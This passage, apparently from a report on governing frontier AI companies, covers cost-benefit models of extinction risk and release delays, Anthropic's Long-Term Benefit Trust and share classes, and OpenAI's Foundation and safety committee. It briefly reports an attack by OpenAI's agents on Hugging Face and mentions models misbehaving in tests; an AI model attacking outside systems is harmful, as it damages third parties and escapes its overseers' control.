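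Jones then ran the calculation 10 million times with different inputs. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of them it was zero, because the danger was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best amount falls to zero if safety spending is five times less effective. Anyone arguing for a large safety budget therefore has to show both that the danger is large and that the work reduces it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

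The calculation is for society as a whole, but an AI company gets only a small part of the benefit of the safety research it pays for, since most of the people this research protects are neither its customers nor its investors. Jones calls these effects on outsiders huge and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Future generations and very small probabilities

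Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight by lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk of extinction if AI brings only wealth. At a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, however, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

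Counting future people in full also has the awkward implication that people today should make extreme sacrifices for even a small reduction in risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on such an argument and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's baseline figure supports them, since it gives no weight to future generations.

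A related worry is that vast outcomes can dominate an expected-value calculation even when they are extremely unlikely. If the future could hold 10^16 people, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation, as many as a vaccine certain to save 10,000. Nobody can check a probability that small, so anyone could justify almost any project by claiming one. Vast gains can have the same effect. Jones finds that, under logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result he calls unappealing.

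A limit on utility per person, as in the models with a curvature above 1, prevents the second problem but not the first, because the number of people has no such limit. For AI, the better reply is that most of the probabilities in dispute are not tiny. A director who ignores every argument based on a one-in-a-trillion chance still has to deal with researchers and company leaders who put the risk at 1%, 10% or 25%.

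### Probabilities nobody knows

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and nobody has a good estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction. Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people cannot agree on the odds or on the right model for working them out. In Jones's first model with logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years if δ is 1%. If δ is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below today's multiple of 6, so society should never start the AI, even under logarithmic utility. Jones says he "completely made up" both values of δ, and informed estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two.

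One response is to average over the possibilities, as Jones does in his simulations, but the average depends on which possibilities he includes. In his main simulations, the chance of extinction ranges from 0% to 2%. When he raises the upper end to 10%, average spending rises from 8.1% of output to 20.7%.

Another response is to look for a plan that works across the whole range. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a company that has promised to keep its monthly risk of catastrophe under a cap and to delay progress by no more than a year. Whether it can do both depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The paper's numerical scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed. In that scenario, the final system would be about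 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to this research, each halving would take 2.9 months. The total would be about 17 months, less than the 30 the deadline leaves.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as this, no plan can keep both promises. Gan's preferred plan, in which safety research comes first and development then follows its original path, requires somewhat higher productivity. At the lowest productivity that works for this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

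A guarantee of this kind doesn't require a single best guess, but someone still has to decide which possibilities to rule out. If directors cannot rule out that safety research achieves nothing, no plan passes the test.

### Waiting, and the people who die in the meantime

A company that delays a release can still go ahead later, but extinction is irreversible. Keeping the choice open therefore has its own value, called option value, which a company overlooks if it compares only releasing now with never releasing.

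Suppose the release with mixed test results, described at the start, is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it causes extinction, while never releasing is worth 60. These values are invented. If there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, releasing now has an expected value of 90. Suppose also that three more months of tests would lower the value of a good release to 98 but would catch a dangerous system half the time, and that a system caught this way would never be released. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.90 × 98 + 0.05 × 60, or 91.2, which is better than releasing now. If the tests could not tell a dangerous system from a safe one, the expected value of waiting would be only 88.2.

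Delay is therefore worthwhile if it can change the decision or make the system safer. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended Jones's model to allow a pause for safety work. After he corrected a coding error in 2025, a pause was the best choice for some inputs. In Gan's analysis, a pause stops the risk of moving to a stronger system, but the risk of running the existing one continues.

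The main argument against waiting is that people are dying of things AI might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) says 170,000 people die each day from all causes. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that an AI far more capable than humans could permanently give them the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, so that they would live about 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk up to 97%.

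This compares launching now with never launching, but Bostrom's later models also allow for waiting. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years when it starts at 50%. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it doesn't. Testing only helps if those in charge let the results change their plans. He suggests moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the system itself.

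In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he counted only people alive today, setting aside the interests of future people, and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The mathematician Olle Häggström sees the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent. The 97% figure also depends on treating a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Jones's models make the same assumption, and he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

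Bostrom's formula also overstates how many deaths a short delay would cause. It assumes 40 years of remaining life at a constant risk of death, so 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of a world population of roughly 8 billion. A three-month delay would therefore lose at most about 16 million lives, and that many only if the system would have prevented every death from its first day. A 0.2% chance of extinction would lose the same number in expectation. If three months of work could lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points, the delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost, even without counting future generations.

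### People who did not agree to the risk

Bostrom compares building such an AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. A surgeon gets the patient's consent first, but most of the people who would die if a release went wrong have never heard of the decision, let alone agreed to it. An expected-value calculation leaves out consent because it adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person.

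People would not all choose the same gamble. By Jones's reasoning, poor people should accept more risk because they have more to gain from higher consumption. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch than the young and healthy. Jones's reasoning also suggests that rich executives should be especially cautious, since more wealth would do little for them. But Growiec and Prettner think the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders or company heads whose careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and whose preferences would override everyone else's.

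Defenders of going ahead can reply that delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a cancer patient who dies during a pause. If every affected person had a veto, nobody could release the system or hold it back, and governments already allow power stations and air travel without asking each person at risk. This reply succeeds against an individual veto, but it does not give a company the right to choose for everyone, because public authorities set the limits on those other risks and the survivors of an accident can claim compensation. Better estimates of the danger would not settle who has the right to choose.

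### What a board can use

These calculations suggest which arguments should carry weight with a board, though they cannot settle whether to release a particular system. Economic growth should count for less than executives may expect. At a curvature of 2, going from 10% growth to unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by 24 points. An executive who argues for releasing the software-writing system because of the good AI will do should be able to say how much sooner this release would bring cures, given what rivals will release anyway.

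How quickly the value of further gains diminishes and how much weight to give future people are largely value judgments. The chance that this system will cause extinction and how much another month of safety work would lower that chance are questions of fact, but nobody can yet measure either. Before it votes, the board can ask management the narrower questions of which result from three more months of testing would change the recommendation, and how likely the tests are to find it if the system is dangerous.

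## A trust that elects the board: Anthropic's design

Directors usually answer to the people who can elect, remove and sue them, and at an ordinary corporation those people are all stockholders. Many companies also pay their directors in shares. Anthropic cites these ties to stockholders as its reason for adding a mission guardian, a body with no financial stake that has legal power over a company to protect its stated purpose. Anthropic's mission guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the company's directors.

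### The case for mission guardians

Anthropic's argument starts from externalities, the good and bad effects of a deal on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic reasons that the larger the externalities, the less ordinary corporate governance will serve the people affected. It expects AI's externalities to be larger than any before, ranging from huge benefits for health to "fundamental threats to humanity," and it thinks laws and social norms have not yet caught up.

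Anthropic does not expect profit and public benefit to conflict often, because its safety research depends on building frontier models, which requires revenue. It wants the trust for extreme events, in which profit and public benefit might conflict badly. For example, the trust could give the company's leaders good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than put being first to market above everything else.

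When a model has mixed test results and a rival is two weeks from launch, a director who votes to wait may cost stockholders billions of dollars. Stockholders can replace her if they are the ones who elect her. Her seat is safer if people with no money at stake elect her instead. This protects her independence, but it does not help her judge whether the model is dangerous.

It also shifts the problem of trust from the directors to the people who choose them. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law calls the selection of five people for this role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The trustees have no financial stake, which removes one reason to choose badly. But it also removes one of the usual reasons to choose carefully, because they don't lose money as an investor would if they elect a bad director.

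### How the trust works

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to exist for a purpose instead of for beneficiaries. Its purpose is the same as the company's. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Because the trust has no beneficiaries, the trust agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough, but not to members of the public, for whose sake the trust exists.

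The trust has places for five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, has chaired it since it began. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The chief executive therefore has a say, but no vote, in who will choose most of his board. Frazier thinks the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

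The trust's main power comes from a special share, called Class T, that lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Those directors held four of the seven board seats at the listing. The share carries no right to profits and generally no other votes.

The company must also give the trustees advance notice of some major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 blog post about the company's charter, found that the trust would get five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half the votes. Five days is enough time to object but not much to find and elect a new director.

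Releasing a model to customers is not among these examples. The trustees can find out about a release by asking, because an agreement with the company entitles them to any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and his co-authors say the company may refuse to protect confidential customer information, or if the expense would clearly be unreasonable and far exceed the benefit. In the example, the trustees could probably obtain the test results if they knew there was something to ask about.

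The trustees could not veto the release. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the company's filing explicitly denies trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise, and they reportedly influenced one model release, but their formal power is over who sits on the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate giving the board the final say on a dangerous model either. Company law still lets the board make that decision.

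### From one seat to a majority

The trust could at first elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic phased in the trust's power because it wanted to be able to correct an experimental design and thought a young company works best when few parties have a say. According to the 2024 post on the charter, the final step was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A commenter on the post noted that Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024 and thought the trust was probably already entitled to elect a majority.

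The trustees were slow to use their rights. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that they appointed Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, to the board. Two of the first five trustees soon left: Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. In 2024, the post on the charter criticized the trust for replacing neither of them and leaving a board seat unfilled.

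On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority of the board, which had grown to seven seats. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether the trust was electing a majority as promised and answered, "Kinda." Kreps resigned the following month. His seat was the one loops found vacant in October, so for about five months the trust had chosen only half of the directors in office. Choosing directors is the trustees' main job, and the empty seat was the one that gave them a majority, though they may have been looking for the right person.

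### Five classes of shares

Anthropic kept the trust when it went public, and gave its founders a new source of power. The prospectus lists five classes of stock. Only Class A is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
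| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The seven founders together own about 8% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, too little to control it through ordinary shares. Their stakes are roughly equal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options. At the $70 to $78 a share in the prospectus, each stake is worth about $17 billion to $19 billion.

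The single Class F share turns that 8% into control of ordinary stockholder votes. Its weight adjusts to always carry 50.1% of those votes, however many new shares the company issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei therefore cannot direct it alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority of founders.

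Investors lost more from this change than the trust did. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for investors from its Series C funding round or later, so that their views would be represented "into the future." Shortly before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock, a class of shares for investors, still elected one director, and common stockholders elected two. After the listing, whoever holds the Class F share can decide all three of those seats, while the trust keeps its four.

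The founders' extra votes can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes back the Class F share after a further 450 days, without paying for it. The founders could therefore keep control for about 18 months after their number falls below three. Libnanews reports that dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the minority of directors, while the trust would keep electing the majority if its own share still existed.

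From then on, directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, The Standard reports. A hostile buyer could not replace all the stockholders' directors at once. thezvi expects the founders to remain in charge until well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, they will make most of the decisions with extreme stakes before the Class F share expires.

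### Who can change or remove the trust

The 2023 rules allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees would then be negotiating with their own appointees. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the powers without the trustees' consent.

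Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. Neither the company's announcement nor the lawyers' account gave the threshold, but reports before the listing put it at 85% of stockholder votes. Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that favored Anthropic's design over OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

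The charter gave the trust more protection. In 2024, changing the trust's charter rights also required the support of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the four elected by the trust would have to agree. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 had no provision for stockholders to override the trust, and it required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. Any means of bypassing the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

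The listing changed the rules again. In thezvi's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This might explain why Anthropic created Class E, which gives employees votes on a few matters but no money. Libnanews reports that, under the final prospectus, the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. None of these sources gives the size of the vote required, so the old figure of 85% may no longer apply.

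Whatever the exact figure, nobody could remove the trust without the founders' agreement. If the rule were still 85% of all stockholder votes and the Class F share counted, the founders themselves would need about 70% of the remaining votes to remove it. thezvi also reads the rule as requiring the founders to agree. In 2023 the failsafe protected investors from the trustees. After the listing, public investors acting alone are probably little threat to the trustees. The founders, whose company the trust is supposed to oversee, are probably a greater one.

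Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T share. Even if someone not bound by the company's mission acquires the share, the directors must still follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose, according to The Standard. But under public benefit corporation law, a duty to balance interests is easy to satisfy. Without the trust, the company would keep its stated purpose but lose the independent body that chooses most of its directors.

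### When the trustees want to stop a launch

Suppose all five trustees learn of the mixed test results and want a three-month delay, while all seven founders want to launch before the rival does. The founders' votes helped elect three of the board's seven directors, and the trust elected the other four.

The trustees begin by explaining their concerns to the four directors they elected. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three and instruct management to wait. The founders' 50.1% does not help them, because stockholders do not vote on model releases. The founders could replace the three directors who already support them, which would not change the result.

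Now suppose one of the four thinks the launch is safe, so the board supports it by four votes to three. The trustees can remove that director, but that alone leaves a three-three tie. Before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, and if that rule still applies, the launch goes ahead. The founders might not even need the tie broken, because management can launch a model unless the board forbids it.

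The trustees therefore need a replacement within two weeks. The new director has to read the test results and form an independent judgment, since directors owe their duties to the corporation and cannot simply follow the trustees' orders. Someone the trustees chose for sharing their view would probably vote to wait. But a qualified person may not want to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies at a few days' notice, during a fight with its founders.

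If the trustees win the vote, the founders can still try to change the trust. On thezvi's reading, they would need the employees' support, and many employees may also want the launch. Arranging a stockholder vote at a listed company takes weeks, so the founders probably could not save this launch date. They might still prevent a second delay, and the trustees would know that when deciding whether to insist on the first.

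The trust is therefore most effective when it acts well before a dispute, by filling every seat and choosing directors who will ask to see test results. Changing the board takes time, so the trust can do less if it waits until a launch is imminent.

### Criticism of the trust

The most serious criticism has been that the trust might have no real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the possibility that this would be obvious to anyone who read the trust agreement. It argues that the trust exists to act against people with enormous incentives to resist it, and that even well-meaning drafters could easily have left it too weak.

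Part of this criticism is now out of date. The trust has real power because it can remove four of seven directors, and by April 2026 it had appointed that many. One suspected loophole also looks less worrying. The 2024 post on the charter raised the concern that stockholders could control the trust through their right to "enforce" it. Someone independent later said that this right is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules, though the post's author had not verified this.

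The trust can still be overruled. Anthropic defended this in its original announcement, saying that the trust is an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. An arrangement nobody could correct would also be dangerous, for instance if the trustees became incompetent or pursued aims of their own. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about the structure in October 2026.

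This is a good argument for having some way to change the trust, but not for every way. The power to correct a badly designed trust can also be used to punish trustees who were right to stop a profitable release. A long delay before any change took effect would make it easier to tell these two uses apart, because a design flaw would still exist a year later, while a dispute over one launch would have passed.

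It also matters who can overrule the trustees. The founders believe they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal interest in a high share price, but the remaining fifth of an $18 billion stake is still $3.6 billion. thezvi reports that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on the shares they have pledged to charity, which would give more voting power to people who have given up some of their own gains. But donors may still want the charity to sell those shares for as much as possible.

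thezvi also argues that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The people it has chosen support this description. Narasimhan runs a drug company, Chris Liddell served in the White House, and Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix. They know how to run large organizations, but none of them made his name in AI safety research. Anthropic's stated aim is for the trustees to have expertise in AI safety as well as national security, public policy and social enterprise.

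One defense of these choices is that much of a board's work on safety is ordinary governance. Someone has to insist that bad test results reach the directors, and the head of a drug company has experience of holding back products until the evidence is good enough. But when testers cannot tell whether a model's misbehavior would be more common in real use, directors whose experience is in management may have to rely on the company's own researchers to explain the uncertainty. Directors who understood the research could question the tests directly. Christiano, who had the clearest background in technical safety research among the first trustees, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, another body meant to protect an AI company's mission, in September 2026.

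## A nonprofit that controls the company: OpenAI's design

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that serves as OpenAI's mission guardian, has two powers that Anthropic's trust lacks. It appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and one of its committees can stop a model release. But the Foundation is less detached from the company than Anthropic's trust is. It owns about a quarter of the company, a financial stake that a mission guardian in the strict sense would not have, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

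### The structure before 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. In 2018 it published a Charter of principles for pursuing that mission. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the Charter's best-known line, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," alongside similar pledges by Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

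The Charter also contains an unusual promise, often called stop-and-assist. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The Charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify.

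In 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times for the first investors, and any profit above that cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive, as it did in November 2023 with Sam Altman, who returned a few days later. AGI was excluded from the commercial arrangements, including Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit was to govern it, so the board could have decided never to sell it.

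In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give most of this up. It said that building AGI would take far more money than it had first imagined, and that it wanted a structure investors would fund. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, lawyers for the two states argued that OpenAI had to keep its public mission. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The table draws on a comparison of the three versions in *Statement on OpenAI's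 Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal and AI safety advocates who opposed the restructuring.

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority stockholder's votes | Appoints the company's directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
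| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the Foundation's powers |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

### Appointing and removing directors

The states' conditions appear in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and in a parallel Delaware statement. The first condition is that the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. OpenAI's investors therefore elect no directors, whereas Anthropic's stockholders elect three of seven.

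This power does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. Others own 74% of the equity, of which Microsoft had about 27 percentage points and employees and other investors had the rest. Fortune (2026) treated this equity as control when it wrote that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring.

However, *Not For Private Gain* found that the company's charter lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, as long as they remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If all shares count and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. On the 2025 figures, that is impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so investors who removed a director for being too cautious could not install a compliant one.

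The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that carry the right to vote for directors. Anthropic's trust receives notice of some similar steps.

### A rule that leaves stockholders out

For most decisions, OpenAI's directors balance interests as the directors of any PBC do. On safety and security, however, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest."

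This could change the decision about the model with mixed test results. Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-month delay would cost stockholders $4 billion and deprive users of benefits worth $1 billion, but would spare outsiders an expected $3 billion of damage from cyberattacks. The board of an ordinary PBC may count all three. The delay would cost $5 billion in total and save $3 billion, so the board could reasonably release the model. It could also reasonably wait, since the law does not require it to add up dollars, and a court would almost certainly accept either choice.

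OpenAI's board must leave out the $4 billion. The delay then costs $1 billion and saves $3 billion, so the board should wait. But if the delay would deprive users of $4 billion in benefits, perhaps because the model speeds up medical research, the mission itself would favor releasing the model.

A director who wants the revenue can still look for a mission-based reason to release. One is that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. That may be true, and the rule allows it because the rival's conduct also affects humanity. Another is that revenue pays for safety research. This comes closer to considering stockholders' interests under another name, but the wording does not clearly exclude money as a means to the mission. The rule probably affects what directors can write down more than what they decide. A board paper that lists lost revenue as a reason to launch is routine at an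 ordinary PBC but would be evidence of a breach at OpenAI.

Much also depends on which decisions count as "safety and security issues." The term covers everything the Foundation's safety committee decides, and a model release clearly qualifies. Lobbying against a safety law might not, and neither might a contract for computing power, even if its cost makes a later pause much harder. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. The directors who apply the rule therefore also have considerable influence over which decisions it covers.

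### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began with much less power than it has now. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, it was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it. Under the 2025 conditions, the committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the company, and a contract between the two gives it an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security.

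The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the model has passed every threshold in the company's safety framework. In the example, the committee could refuse the release because of its doubts, even though the results were within the rules. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade or replace a director within two weeks to stop it. By May 2026, the SSC had formally delayed two releases.

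Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board. He can attend all its meetings, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive and anything else they get on AI safety and security. He has no such right to information that management keeps from the directors. The memorandum does not bar the other members from the company's board.

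The committee's independence also depends on the Foundation's board. The 2025 conditions refer to a September 2024 resolution for the details of the SSC's authority, but OpenAI had not published that resolution or the contract by September 2026. The Foundation must notify California before materially changing the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not let the state veto the change.

### Two boards, mostly the same people

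Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both. If the Foundation voted on whether to remove the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the voters would be deciding on their own seats. Anthropic's trustees and directors are different people, so its trustees can criticize the board without criticizing themselves.

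One defense of the overlap between the boards is that it provides the Foundation with directors who know the business. Another is that directors must put the mission first on either board when they decide safety and security questions, so their two roles should not conflict there. Their roles still conflict on all other questions, including whether a decision concerns safety at all. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

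A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY had been appointed to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. A customer does not always gain from a hasty release, and banks have more reason than most to fear an AI system that can break into networks. Altman has the clearest conflict. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, puts his personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at over $2 billion.

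The Foundation's stake in the company gives it a financial reason to want growth. The stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a release that raised the company's value by 1% would make the Foundation about $2 billion richer. For comparison, OpenAI said in March that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, adapting to AI and other causes. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this favors speed over caution. The prospect of more shares should have little effect on a decision to delay a release by three months, because 15 years leaves plenty of time to recover. The existing stake is a stronger temptation, but the mission-only rule forbids directors to consider its value, since the Foundation is a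 stockholder too.

### What the attorneys general can do

*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes Delaware's attorney general as the legal representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." The restructuring conditions give the two states several ways to watch over those beneficiaries' interests.

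California must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a cut in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The state can hire experts to review any of these steps at the Foundation's expense. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. Disputes over the memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

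The notice gives officials time to sue, but not a veto. OpenAI also does not have to notify them before it releases a model. In the example, California officials might hear about the mixed test results at the next quarterly meeting, which could be two months after the launch. The attorneys general are better placed to protect the structure than to judge a particular decision.

The states' powers over charities extend beyond the list of conditions, because the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public. Not For Private Gain argues that the states could therefore intervene if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. The states would need evidence of those reasons, and the group wants them to require the committee to record its decisions in writing as it makes them.

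### Compliance after a year

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in 2026, before the first anniversary. The group calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public," so it had reason to look for failures. It checked 20 commitments and rated five as met. It presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the resources for the Foundation and the independence of the company's board. It judged that OpenAI had partly met its commitment to protect teenagers and others, and it could not tell whether the required board committees existed. It left the last two commitments open because their deadlines had not passed.

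OpenAI has since met one of those deadlines, which was to have a second director serving only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but the memorandum did not require OpenAI to appoint a safety expert or give the new director a seat on the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk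 of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The other open commitment was the company's first public report on its progress toward the mission, which was due around the end of October. OpenAI had not published the report when Not For Private Gain wrote, and it is unclear whether the company has since. The group wants the report to explain what the SSC may approve, when it has used its powers and how it learned of safety incidents. The memorandum requires the report to demonstrate progress but does not list these topics, so a report could comply without covering any of them.

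Staffing may matter more for the SSC's daily work. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

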